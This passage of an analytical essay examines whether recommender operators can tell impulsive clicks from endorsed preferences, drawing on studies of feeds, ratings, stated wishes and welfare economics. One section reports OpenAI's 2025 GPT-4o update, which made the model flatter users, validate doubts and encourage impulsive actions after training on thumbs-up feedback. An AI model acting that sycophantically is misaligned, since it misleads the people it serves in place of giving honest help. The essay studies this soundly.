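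The proof that this works assumes that what a user sees doesn't depend on when she visited before, which would be false for a feed that adapts to every visit. The method also needs a lot of data. To test it at different fading rates, the researchers used about a million sessions from one simulated user. A real person who opened the app twenty times a day would take 140 years to produce that many, though a platform could pool data from users it considered similar. When the two effects faded at the same rate, the estimates of what the user valued were very poor even with this much data.

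A woman might have wanted to quit an app for two years and still open it every morning before she is fully awake. If she would do this whatever the app had shown her the day before, her visits should mostly raise the base rate and would reveal little about what she values. But if certain content sustains the compulsion for weeks, the method assigns that content a high a₂, just as it would for someone who loved the content and came back at the same times.

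Agarwal and colleagues, who set long-term addiction aside, expect the method to be right only in direction and on average. The results of *Digital Addiction* suggest that the case they set aside may be common. In that experiment, a three-week change in use still affected behavior six weeks later, and in the model fitted to it, giving in to temptation raises later use through habit. A lapse can therefore have lasting effects on return visits too. (Lasting effects aren't proof of a lapse either, since people may also come back because they have learned to use something well.)

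Shirali's model relies on the reflective self in another way. Impulse determines only how long a user engages, while a "fully rational" system 2 accepts or refuses each recommendation. The algorithm, which is designed to prolong engagement, learns about users from these decisions, so a user can teach it what she wants by refusing recommendations.

This may take patience. Suppose that calm music is worth 5 to the listener at work and her favorite singer's distracting songs are worth 4, but she stays for ten songs by the singer and only four calm ones. If she accepts both, the algorithm won't switch to calm music. To change that, she has to accept the singer less than 40 percent of the time, and she loses 4 now with each refusal. If the algorithm recommends the singer by default because of other listeners' tastes, then by Shirali's formula refusing is worthwhile only if she looks more than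 5 / (5 − 4) = 5 recommendations ahead. A button that signals disinterest at a loss to her of only 0.1 would reduce this to 3.5.

A listener who looks only three recommendations ahead and a listener who really prefers the singer both accept the singer every time. Because their choices are identical, the algorithm can't tell them apart, even though both have a rational system 2 that knows exactly what each song is worth.

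The woman who opens the app half asleep is a harder case because her decision to engage is itself impulsive. Agarwal and colleagues allow for this, giving the example of picking up the phone to check for notifications. Shirali's algorithm would treat her failure to refuse anything as a considered preference for whatever it had been showing her. The button might help her if she pressed it at a calmer moment, but the operator would then be relying on what she told him rather than on what she did.

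## Assuming that stated wishes speak for the person

A *stated wish* is what a person says she wants, in a survey, rating, setting or instruction. A user who presses "not interested" or writes "fewer clips after ten, please" tells the operator something he would otherwise have to infer. If stated wishes come from the reflective self and clicks come partly from impulse, the operator can treat a click as a lapse when it conflicts with what she says. He can do this without knowing her beta, and even if she doesn't foresee her lapses, since she can rate a session after it ends.

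*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop at which 18 experts on seven major platforms agreed that many platforms already predict users' survey answers and use the predictions in ranking. Engagement still counts for much more, partly because people click far more often than they answer surveys.

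### Two weighted sums

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, designed a recommender around the difference between what people choose and how they rate it afterwards. In their model, each item has a lasting value to the user, which they call *enrichment*, and a *temptation*, which is its immediate appeal. The user picks the item with the highest choice score, then rates it according to a second score:

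choice score = c × value + (1 − c) × temptation

rating score = r × value + (1 − r) × temptation

The weights *c* and *r* lie between 0 and 1 and can differ from user to user. Anwar and colleagues assume that *r* is larger than *c* for everyone, because people usually think more when they rate something than when they choose it.

Suppose that *c* is 0.25 and *r* is 0.75, and that a documentary has a value of 8 and a temptation of 0. Its choice score is 2 and its rating score is 6. If we swap the two qualities, so that value is 0 and temptation is 8, and also swap the two weights in each sum, so that *c* is 0.75 and *r* is 0.25, the scores are still 2 and 6. The scores stay the same for any item and any weights, because the swaps only change the order of the two terms in each sum.

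Suppose the same user can also watch a clip with a choice score of 6 and a rating score of 2, and she picks it.

| | Documentary | Clip |
|---|---|---|
| Choice score | 2 | 6 |
| Rating score | 6 | 2 |
| Value if *c* is 0.25 and *r* is 0.75 | 8 | 0 |
| Value if *c* is 0.75 and *r* is 0.25 | 0 | 8 |

With the first pair of weights, she passed up something worth 8 for something worthless, so her click was a lapse, while with the second pair, she chose well and her ratings are misleading. The second reading could be right, because people can also give in to temptation when they rate. She may give documentaries five stars because she likes to think of herself as someone who watches them, and give two stars to the clips that actually cheer her up.

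To label this click, the operator only needs to know whether *r* or *c* is larger. If *r* is larger, the scores imply that the documentary is worth at least 6 and the clip at most 2. If *c* is larger, the bounds for the documentary and the clip are swapped. Nothing in the scores shows which weight is larger.

The inequality doesn't determine how valuable or tempting an item is. If *c* is 0 and *r* is 1, the documentary's scores of 2 and 6 mean a value of 6 and a temptation of 2. If *c* is 0.25 and *r* is 0.5, they mean a value of 14 and a temptation of −2.

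Changing the assumed effect of temptation on ratings can change a label even when a user's choices and ratings agree. Suppose a thriller has a choice score of 6 and a rating score of 5, while a drama has scores of 2 and 4. The user picks the thriller and would also rate it higher, so her choice seems safe to call endorsed. Suppose also that each score is a weighted average of how tempting the film is and what it is worth to her. If temptation has a weight of 0 in ratings and 1 in choices, the thriller is worth 5 and the drama 4, and the label is correct. If those weights are 0.25 and 0.75, the thriller is worth 4.5 and the drama 5, so picking the thriller was a lapse, and temptation raised her rating of it as well.

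In practice, Anwar and colleagues describe every user and item with a few numbers instead of estimating each item separately. They assume that an item has some value and some temptation for everybody, plus personal differences that average out to zero. This may narrow down the sizes, because the same few numbers have to fit many people's choices and ratings. But the model imposes the same structure on value as on temptation, so without the inequality, an analyst could swap the two for all users at once and fit the data equally well.

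Their tests don't check the inequality either. In one, their method gave 1,000 simulated users more value than four rival methods did. These users typically had a *c* of about 0.25 and an *r* of about 0.75, and the researchers redrew any weights that violated the inequality.

The other test used a random sample of 32 million ratings from MovieLens, a website where people rate films. MovieLens doesn't record which films people chose from a list, so the researchers used the times of the ratings to simulate the choices. They also set *r* to 1, which means that ratings measure value perfectly. They argue that this is reasonable because the site mainly collects ratings and doesn't show films. Their method again did better than recommending the films with the highest ratings, because it takes into account whether people will watch them. So the method may well get people to watch more films that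 they would rate highly, but the test assumes that those are the films they value.

### How far saying and clicking diverge

Several studies suggest that people don't always approve of what they click on, although the difference between clicks and approval depends a lot on the content and the kind of click. If there were no difference, ratings would be of little use to the operator.

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American Twitter users: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. The researchers asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like each of these. Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than those from the chronological feed. Twitter's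 own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm.

These differences are small, and the overall one favors the algorithm. Engagement and stated wishes didn't conflict for most of this feed. The study compared whole feeds rather than individual clicks, so we can't tell from it how often a participant engaged with a tweet she didn't want to see.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied different kinds of engagement on the same platform, now called X. They asked 715 American users how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and achievement, and used a language model to detect the same values in posts. Users' rankings of the values had an average correlation of 0.30 with how often the accounts they followed expressed those values. The correlation with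 what the algorithm promoted was −0.15, so it tended to promote posts expressing values its users cared less about.

Likes and reposts matched people's stated values fairly well, with average correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies hardly matched them, with average correlations of −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people often reply to posts they object to, and that the algorithm, which gives predicted replies a lot of weight, then shows them more such posts. They haven't tested this explanation directly. An operator also couldn't conclude that the replies were lapses, because while some people regret arguing with strangers, others think that false or cruel posts deserve an answer and would endorse their replies.

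In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave young American adults one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. Participants then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources but didn't engage with those sources more. All 20 people in the final sample had engaged with low-quality news and then given that kind of news at most one coin, because the researchers had excluded the four who showed no such gap. The study is therefore more useful for understanding people with a gap than for estimating how common they are.

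Some of the difference between what people say they want and what they watch may come from what the feed offers them. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested a browser extension for the YouTube Shorts feed that lets users list what they want to see more of and what they want to avoid. For eight participants, the extension also asked about their wishes while they watched and kept adjusting the feed by simulating searches and likes and inserting videos. Seven others had to go to a separate page to change their wishes or apply them again.

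Over ten days, videos of the kinds people had asked for made up 49.3 percent of the first group's feeds and 58.7 percent of its viewing time. For the second group, the figures were 20.3 and 21.0 percent. So people watched what they had asked for when it was there, which doesn't fit the idea that they only say they want such videos. But the groups were tiny, and the extension kept reminding the first group of their wishes, so it may have changed their behavior as well as their feeds.

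People in the first group also revised their wishes an average of 11.5 times each, compared with 0.14 times in the second. One person in the second group forgot that the extension existed. An operator who relied on a settings page might be serving wishes that a user wrote down once and hasn't thought about since.

### An anchor for the other signals

People click far more often than they say what they want, so an operator may want to use a few statements to interpret the rest of their behavior. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, developed a way to do this and applied it to notifications that Twitter sent to millions of users. In their model, each notification is either valuable or not, but this can't be observed directly. They pick one behavior as an *anchor* and assume they know how likely a notification is to be valuable when that behavior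 occurs. Their anchor was the "See less often" button, which they assumed users never press on a notification they value.

A simplified calculation with made-up numbers shows how the anchor helps. Suppose users value half of their notifications, never press the button on those, and press it on 1 percent of notifications overall. They must then press it on 2 percent of the notifications they don't value. Now suppose they press it on 0.1 percent of the notifications they retweet. If pressing depends only on value, then users don't value 5 percent of the notifications they retweet, because 2 percent of 5 percent is 0.1 percent. A retweeted notification therefore has a 95 percent chance of being valued. The operator can repeat this calculation for every other behavior.

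The result depends heavily on how the behaviors relate to each other. If users press the button on 3 percent of the notifications they open, the same calculation implies that 150 percent of those notifications lack value. Milli, Belli and Hardt got impossible results like this for almost every behavior with their simplest model. They then accounted for actions that require others, such as opening a notification before replying to the tweet. The results became possible, but most behaviors now seemed to be signs that the user did *not* value the notification. Finally, they added a connection between opening a notification and pressing "See less often", because people often open the notification first, probably to find out what it is.

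The last change reversed many of the conclusions. For notifications whose video the user watched, the estimated chance that she valued the notification rose from 25 to 77 percent. For those where she stayed on the tweet for more than 12 seconds, it rose from 25 to 95 percent. The anchor and the users' behavior were the same in both models.

The change made sense, since people do open things to see what they are. But Milli, Belli and Hardt also preferred the final model because it matched their expectation that every behavior except opting out of notifications should be a sign of value. That expectation is part of what an operator worried about lapses wants to check. The researchers also had to assume that none of the notifications Twitter sent at random were valuable and that half of those chosen by an algorithm were.

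The anchor assumption could also fail. A user might press "See less often" on an upsetting post that she was glad to have seen, or on a post about a subject she has had enough of for one day. Milli, Belli and Hardt rejected another possible anchor, the favorite button, because people also use it to bookmark a tweet or to end a conversation. They recommend studying why users act as they do, and say that the anchor and the model determine what "value" means.

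A lapse can also keep a user from stating her wishes. In the final model, button presses can depend on whether the user has opened the notification, but not on how absorbed she is in what she found there. Suppose a feed operator used a similar model, and some users were too absorbed in clips they didn't endorse to press anything. Those clips would get few complaints relative to how much they were watched, so the operator would wrongly infer from the model that users valued them.

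### Saying is also behavior

A survey answer is something a person does in a situation, so it is part of her policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it just as it applies to a click. If a user says she doesn't want clips, her planner may have turned a dislike of clips into an honest answer, or a love of clips into one that sounds respectable. The operator can't tell which without assuming something about how people answer questions.

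People make mistakes when they answer questions, as they do when they click, though often different ones. The order of the questions can cause some of these mistakes. A user who answers a question about how well she slept before rating last night's videos may rate them lower than if she had rated them first. Researchers commonly randomize the order, as Milli and colleagues did with the tweets in their study, which helps with averages over hundreds of people. But it doesn't help an operator decide which of the two possible ratings is right for a single user, who answered the questions in only one order.

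Another problem is that people describe themselves in flattering ways. To reduce this problem, Kim and colleagues had participants build a news feed for an invented person, such as a curious 18-year-old with no fixed politics. The participants favored trustworthy sources, and their feeds were less similar to an engagement-ranked feed than random feeds were. But this method changed the question from what participants want for themselves to what they would choose for someone else. Many people would give an 18-year-old a healthier feed than the one they want for themselves after work.

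People also don't always know what they want until something prompts them to think about it. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to describe a feed they would like. Half then answered questions from an interviewing program, and the other half wrote a second description with the help of written advice. The researchers built each person one feed from the first description and another from the interview or second description, then asked them to compare the two. In the interview group, 48 percent preferred the feed based on the interview, 29 percent the one based on their first description, and 23 percent had no preference. In the other group, preferences were split almost evenly.

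One participant asked for sports news and got a first feed that was mostly about soccer. When the interviewer asked which leagues to cover, the participant named American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts. The first request was incomplete, and a few questions were enough to improve it. But more questions didn't always help. Some people who preferred their first feed found the other one repetitive because they had specified too much.

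These percentages are based on people's own comparisons of two things they had said, not on a comparison of what they say with what they click on. The interview also seems to have changed people's standards. People who had been interviewed gave lower ratings even to the feed based on their first description, written before the interview. Popowski and colleagues think the interview may have made people reflect more on what they wanted. That is plausible, but an operator with both sets of ratings would still have to decide whether the stricter ratings were more accurate or the people giving them had just become fussier.

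Settings have similar problems. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let people rank their own X feeds by the values they wanted to see expressed. People could usually tell the result from the original feed in a blind test, but this got harder as they combined more values. Someone who adjusts six sliders may not notice that the feed isn't what she had in mind, so leaving them alone doesn't mean she is satisfied. The new rankings were almost unrelated to the engagement-based ones, with an average rank correlation of 0.06. Shuffling the posts at random would also give a correlation of about zero, so this result doesn't show that people's wishes were opposed to their engagement.

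Some biases are also sincere and survive reflection. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each participant's roughly twenty tweets by whether the participant wanted to see tweets like them. The new feeds were less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based ones, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from showing fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility toward the participant's own side fell, while hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. The researchers suggest that favoring one's own side may be partly deliberate, not just a reflex. However, they had only about twenty tweets per person, and people might welcome civil posts from their opponents if there were more of them. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study built politically mixed feeds, although for someone else.

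### When approval is itself an impulse

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The company thinks this and several other changes together weakened its main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback sometimes favors more agreeable answers. In a small trial before the release, users seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' response and released the update, which it later called the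 wrong decision.

A thumbs-up can be impulsive, even though it explicitly states approval and so looks more trustworthy than watch time. It takes less than a second, and a user may give it just after reading that her business plan is brilliant. In Anwar and colleagues' terms, the weight on lasting value may be no higher in this kind of rating than in an ordinary choice. If it is lower, their method would get the labels backwards. They justify their assumption by saying that people reflect when they rate things, which is more believable for a film review written the next day than for a button under every reply. An operator would have to consider each kind of feedback separately.

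In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would probably help, since a user may be less pleased with praise for a business plan once the plan has failed. But long-term satisfaction is also self-reported, and a person who has spent a year with a flattering assistant may be very satisfied with it.

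The case doesn't prove that the users who pressed thumbs-up were lapsing. OpenAI doesn't say how they felt later, and some may have wanted a flattering assistant even on reflection. Whatever users thought of the update, it failed OpenAI's own written standard for model behavior, which discouraged sycophancy. People in the trial had liked the model, but user feedback after the release helped convince the company that something was wrong. OpenAI had to decide which feedback to believe, and it acknowledges that interpreting feedback correctly is its responsibility.

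### Standing to speak for oneself

So far, we have treated stated wishes as evidence, to be trusted as far as they are accurate. A user might reasonably object that when she tells the operator to turn off autoplay at eleven, she is making a request, and it would be strange for him to refuse on the grounds that people in her mood often say such things.

The same is true of the party guest. If she says "please take these away from me", the host should normally move the bowl, even if he suspects she would enjoy the rest of the chips. She may be wrong about what would make her happy, but it is her evening, and she has a standing to decide about it that he lacks. People routinely grant each other this standing without assuming that anyone is infallible. A waiter, for example, brings the dish a customer orders even if he thinks she won't like it.

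A click doesn't carry the same authority as a stated wish, because the person who clicks usually isn't asking for anything beyond the item itself. One of Kim and colleagues' participants liked a post about a conspiracy theory and then got a flood of similar posts. The platform had treated a reaction to one post as a request for more. The participant would have had much less reason to complain if they had asked for more conspiracy theories.

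People can also have reasons that an operator wouldn't guess. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite research that found some users want to avoid misinformation entirely, while others want to see it so they can talk about it with friends and relatives who have seen it. An operator who removed it for everyone's good would fail the second group, but one who let users decide wouldn't need to know their reasons.

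This is a strong argument for following clear instructions, but it covers only what the user actually asked for. A thumbs-up for one reply isn't an instruction to flatter her from then on, and a five-star rating for *Lawrence of Arabia* isn't a request for more four-hour films. The further the operator generalizes from what she said, the more he relies on his own theory of what she wants. The extension that Barua and colleagues tested suggested new wishes based on what people had been watching, and people could add a suggestion without leaving the feed. An accepted suggestion has more authority than a click, but probably less than a wish that a user came up with and wrote herself.

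An operator can also follow a user's instruction without labeling her behavior as impulsive or endorsed. If she asks not to be shown clips after eleven, the operator has a good reason to stop showing them. He still doesn't know whether the clips she watched last night were lapses, and he may not need to. But if he uses her request to train a model that labels other users' late clicks, he can't appeal to her authority over her own wants to justify those labels, because she can't speak for people who never asked for anything.

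A person's authority to decide for herself also doesn't help much when she gives conflicting instructions. A user who sets a limit at noon and overrides it at eleven that night has made two clear requests, and she is the same person both times. The operator could follow the most recent request, which would make limits useless, or give priority to the one she made in a calmer moment.

Anwar and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask new users to choose between their recommender and one based on engagement. They predict that, if people do have two selves, users would always choose theirs, because it serves the self making the choice. But the operator decides when to ask. If he asked User B at one in the morning, between two clips, she might well choose the engagement-based recommender. To disregard that answer, he would need a reason to think that her reflective self has more authority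 than her impulsive one, and he can't get that reason from either answer.

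## What makes these assumptions normative

An operator who assumes a form of bias, trusts a user's advance decisions or goes by what she tells him is adding something that her behavior doesn't contain. Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions "normative assumptions", and it is tempting to think that their theorem shows the name is right. But there are three claims here, and people often run them together:

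1. Behavior does not fix the labels.
2. Anyone who labels the clicks therefore needs a further assumption.
3. That assumption is normative, which means that it concerns what counts as a person's good or as rational conduct, and that observation alone can't establish it.

The theorem proves that behavior doesn't determine the labels, so we need a further assumption to assign them. It doesn't show that this assumption is normative. Suppose a thermometer always shows the true temperature plus some fixed error. If we know nothing about the error, the readings are consistent with any temperature, however many we take. We have to assume something about the error, but that assumption isn't normative, and we can check it by putting the thermometer in melting ice. Similarly, click data can't show which clicks were lapses, but a brain scan or a long conversation might.

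Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because the assumptions express beliefs about which reward functions are likely and about what is roughly rational. The first kind of belief sounds like an ordinary empirical one, like a belief about how many people enjoy football. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe their result as an instance of David Hume's point that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from what is. In their version, a person's behavior is the "is" and her reward function is the "ought".

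What a person wants is also a fact about her. "She wants to sleep" describes her just as "she is tapping the screen" does, and inferring her wants from her behavior looks more like the old problem of how anyone knows other people's minds than a value judgment. The assumptions are normative only if the reward function represents what is good for her, or what someone who wants to help her should give her. An operator who labels clicks does use it that way, so the assumptions may well be normative, but this needs a separate argument.

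### Two observers who agree on every fact

The argument has three premises:

- Calling a click a lapse means ranking two of the person's wants and saying that the one she acted on had less authority to speak for her.
- Two observers could agree on every fact about her, including her brain and everything she says, and still disagree about the ranking.
- If two people agree on every fact and mean the same thing by their words, but still disagree, they disagree about a norm.

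If all of these are true, no set of facts is enough to label the click, so whoever labels it also relies on a norm.

The premise about ranking comes from using the word "lapse" to decide which want to serve. A viewer who is still awake at one in the morning wants the next clip and also wants to be asleep. If "lapse" meant only that these wants conflict, the operator couldn't use it to choose between them.

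To test the premise about the observers, suppose this viewer decided at breakfast to be in bed by eleven. Both observers know when she will tap, what every neuron in her brain is doing and how she would answer any question at any hour. They know that at breakfast she would call last night's session a waste, and that at one in the morning she would call it the only part of the day that belongs to her. The first observer thinks the breakfast answer reflects what she really wants, because she is rested then and can see the whole day. The second thinks that at breakfast she is thinking like an employee, and that only at night does she appreciate how much she needs the time. Another measurement wouldn't settle their disagreement, because they both already know what the result would be.

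Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, has an example that comes close to this. A family of economists agrees on a model in which each option has two scores, and people choose the option with the highest first score among those whose second score is above some threshold. We can apply it to a user with three videos and a threshold of 3:

| | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
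| Clip | 9 | 4 |
| Lecture | 3 | 8 |
| Film | 10 | 1 |

The film fails the threshold and the clip beats the lecture, so the user watches the clip. Norman thinks the first score is how much a video stands out and the second is how good it is for her. He thinks she chose the more eye-catching of two acceptable videos and passed up the better one, the lecture. Norma thinks he has the scores the wrong way round, and that the user chose the best video she noticed but overlooked a film she would have liked slightly more. Their daughter Felicity thinks both scores are preferences and that the user struggles to reconcile them.

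The family members agree only about choices, so other evidence might help them. Bernheim suggests that Norma might concede if people's reports of their well-being tracked the second score but not the first. He expects the reports to track both, because attractive options tend to stand out. Felicity wouldn't have to concede either way, because she could say that the survey answers reflected only one set of preferences.

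The two observers disagree about more than the meaning of the word "lapse". If we give them a separate word for each meaning, they agree that the click went against what the viewer wants at breakfast and satisfied what she wants at night. They still disagree about which of these wants someone trying to serve her should follow.

Even a precise definition of a lapse contains a normative assumption. A designer might stipulate that a click is a lapse if the user would disown it at nine the next morning after thinking about it for ten minutes. Whether she would disown it is a psychological fact, and with enough data he could get every label right under that definition. But he chose nine in the morning rather than one in the morning, and ten minutes rather than a week, and the second observer will ask why those conditions should count.

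Labels can depend on normative assumptions without being a matter of taste. A moral realist can hold that one of the observers is wrong about which want has authority, as long as the mistake isn't about anything they could measure. Normative assumptions can also be uncontroversial. Nearly everyone agrees that when someone taps on a video because she misread the title, the tap shouldn't count as evidence of what she wants.

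The assumptions that operators use to choose among labelings are part empirical and part normative:

| Assumption | What evidence could settle | What would still be open |
|---|---|---|
| Users are present-biased | How much extra weight each user gives to tonight | Whether the extra weight is an error |
| Users foresee their lapses | Whether each user correctly predicted what she would do | Whether her earlier plan outranks her later choice |
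| Stated wishes speak for the user | Whether she means what she says and would say it again | Whether her answers outrank her clicks |

### Looking inside the person

A psychologist could object that the observers underrate their own evidence. Facts about what caused a click seem relevant to whether it was a lapse, and experimenters have ways to find those facts.

One method separates habits from actions that aim at a result. After a rat learns to press a lever for food, experimenters make the food unappealing, for example by pairing it with illness, and then give the rat the lever again without delivering any food. If the rat presses less, it was pressing to get the food, but if it presses as much as before, the pressing was a habit. Rats with a little training usually press less, while rats with a lot of training often keep pressing. The operator of a feed could imagine a similar test in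 which a user watches her favorite kind of clip until she is sick of it, and the operator checks whether she still opens the app when she sits down on the bus.

Other research separates wanting from liking. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and others found that rats with almost no dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, make no effort to get food, but still show facial signs of pleasure when someone puts sugar in their mouths. Raising dopamine can make animals work harder for something sweet without making them seem to enjoy it more. If the same is true of people using their phones, a user could feel a strong pull toward the next clip and enjoy it very little.

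Armstrong and Mindermann themselves give an example in which looking inside an agent reveals an aim that can't be read from the agent's actions. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, kings and tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and be going by the odds, or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and think his confidence means he has the tens. These aims are opposites, but either would lead a rational Alice to call in this hand.

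Suppose Alice is a program and we can read its code. One version estimates the chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below one half. The first version is trying to make money, while the second is trying to win Bob over by losing to him. Armstrong and Mindermann add that this works only if we are confident that a variable with a name like "chance of winning" really represents that. If Alice were human, someone would have to work out what the signals in her brain represent without variable names to help.

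If researchers solved that problem and an operator learned exactly which process produced each click, he could rule out many silly decompositions. He would still need to know which processes should count as expressing what the user endorses. Someone who fastens her seat belt even in a parked car is acting from habit, but few would call that a lapse. A father who gets up at three to comfort a crying baby may feel no pull to do it and no pleasure in it, but he wholeheartedly wants to be someone who gets up. An operator who calls a click a lapse because it came from habit, or because the user wanted the clip without liking it, is assuming that habits and joyless wants shouldn't count. That assumption is sometimes right, but the experiments don't establish it.

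The poker example has the same limit, because it gives Alice only one aim at a time. Suppose instead that she wants both the money and Bob, and the code contains a routine for each want and a rule for combining them. We could read every line without learning which routine represents what she really wants. Even if a programmer had named one of them "true goal", the name wouldn't prove that it was, just as the names of the other variables don't prove what they represent.

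Evidence that a mental process has failed at its own function is more useful. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) cite their earlier work on drug addiction. The brain has a system that learns which cues predict rewards, and they argue that addictive drugs make this system malfunction when the user encounters cues linked to the drug. The user's choices near those cues then rest on false forecasts, so they recommend relying on choices made under other conditions, such as advance commitments. Whether a forecast is false doesn't depend on anyone's values. The only normative assumption here is that choices based on false forecasts shouldn't count, which hardly anyone would dispute. But Bernheim warns that addiction is a distinctive condition of the brain, and that the evidence about it doesn't justify the same conclusion in every case where people's choices change over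 time.

### How welfare economists handle inconsistent choices

Economists have to decide what to do when people's choices conflict, because they normally use choices to measure whether a policy makes people better off. Their main proposals lead to different conclusions about the late-night viewer, although all of them are compatible with the same account of what she did.

The most popular proposal is to correct her choices. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who wrote *Nudge*, want to make people "better off, as judged by themselves". They consider a decision bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends a similar method, which he calls purifying preferences. He thinks someone's preferences are good evidence about her well-being when she is well informed and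 her judgment is undistorted, but that satisfying them is not the same as making her life go well. He lists inertia, inattention, myopia and addiction among the distortions.

Applying this method to the viewer requires a normative assumption, because complete self-control only means that she carries out what she has resolved to do. At breakfast she resolved to go to bed at eleven, but if at one in the morning she resolved to finish the series, complete self-control would keep her awake until she had. To conclude that she would have gone to bed, we have to assume that the breakfast resolution is the one she should carry out. Better information doesn't settle the question either if she already knows how tired she will be.

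Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that the method assumes a perfectly rational agent is trapped inside each person's psychology, when such an agent may not exist. They imagine Joe, who chooses between cream cake and fruit in a cafeteria and takes whichever is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner has Joe's tastes and feelings but makes no errors, knows everything in print and has perfect self-control. According to Thaler and Sunstein, SuperReasoner's choice should reveal what Joe really prefers.

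SuperReasoner knows exactly how much good the fruit would do him and how much he would enjoy the cake, but this may not be enough to determine which is better overall. If it isn't, he still feels drawn to whichever is in front, as Joe does, and Infante and colleagues see no principle of reasoning that he would violate by taking it. His choices would then depend on the display too, even though he makes no mistakes, and Joe would have no hidden preference to discover.

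They also describe a field experiment in which workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when people tend to be hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy than those who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. The hour of choosing seems a poor reason to want a different snack next week, so the difference looks irrational, but we can't tell from it whether the apple or the Mars bar is the right choice. Likewise, a viewer setting next week's bedtime may choose 11 p.m. if asked after breakfast and 1 a.m. if asked after a hard day.

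Many psychologists distinguish a fast, automatic System 1 from a slow, reflective System 2. Infante and colleagues doubt that System 2 is the inner agent. It evolved later, and its main function may be to help System 1 when System 1 runs into difficulty. If so, there is little reason to expect System 2 to have complete and consistent preferences of its own. This is a problem for the two-self model of the video feed, in which the reflective self always assigns a definite value to each item.

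Infante and colleagues acknowledge that the objection has limits. If two companies sell the same electricity at different prices, a customer who picks the more expensive one has almost certainly made a mistake. They also think that a model with two systems may be reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries to quit and fails. A viewer who has deleted and reinstalled the app six times resembles the drug user more than she resembles Joe. For less clear cases, they suggest that economists could remove inconsistencies from people's preferences to make a model usable, as long as they don't claim to have found what people really want. Under this advice, an operator could count clips watched after midnight as lapses for convenience, but he couldn't then tell users that he was correcting their mistakes.

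Bernheim and Rangel work from people's choices rather than looking for hidden preferences. They discard a choice only if there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options, for instance because she overlooked some of them, forgot something relevant or wrongly predicted the consequences. Their example is an American in Britain who looks only to the left before stepping into the road. They call one option better than another if, in the remaining choices, the person never picks the second when both are available. When her choices conflict, they leave open which option is better.

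By this rule, if the viewer stays up because she thinks it is still eleven, the operator can disregard her clicks and go by what she does when she can see a clock. If she knows the time, her choice tonight and her choice yesterday both count. Take the viewer with a beta of 0.7, for whom a late video brings pleasure worth 6 tonight and tiredness worth −8 tomorrow. Tonight, she would need to be paid at least 0.4 to skip it. Yesterday, she would have agreed to pay up to 2 tonight to avoid it, because she was discounting the fee, the pleasure and the tiredness equally. The operator can conclude only that the video is worth between −2 and 0.4 to her. Since this range includes zero, he can't label the click as impulsive or endorsed.

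Bernheim and Rangel conclude that choice patterns can't settle whether a choice made in advance, like the viewer's yesterday, should count for more than one made in the moment. They consider the view that the advance choice is better because temptation isn't at work, and the opposite view, that people think too abstractly about a pleasure beforehand and appreciate it properly only in the moment. Counting doesn't settle the question either. The viewer would refuse the video on every earlier day and accept it only tonight, so counting days favors refusing. But she mostly faces the choice at night, so counting actual decisions favors accepting. She might also judge best under a condition that rarely occurs.

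They do find one way to arrive at the economists' usual practice of setting beta to 1, which is to ignore choices that people make in stages and keep only complete plans that they commit to at a single moment. For someone deciding how to spread her spending over time, the best plans are then the ones she would choose at the first moment, and if that moment is short, this is close to setting beta to 1. But her preferences at the first moment prevail largely because her later selves can't choose the past, so nobody can observe what they would have wanted for it. That is a weak reason to conclude that the viewer's earlier self knew better than she does at one in the morning.

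Bernheim is skeptical of always taking the long view. He points out that many cultures value living in the moment, and that people are more likely to regret working too much than too little. He wonders whether economists who favor the long-run standard are just successful workaholics who think everyone else should be like them.

His own approach still contains normative assumptions, which he states as premises. The main one is that each person is the best judge of her own well-being, as long as she understands what she is choosing. A choice driven by a craving therefore still counts as evidence of what is good for her, unless she misunderstood it. This assumption is modest and fairly attractive, but it leaves an operator without a label in most cases the operator cares about.

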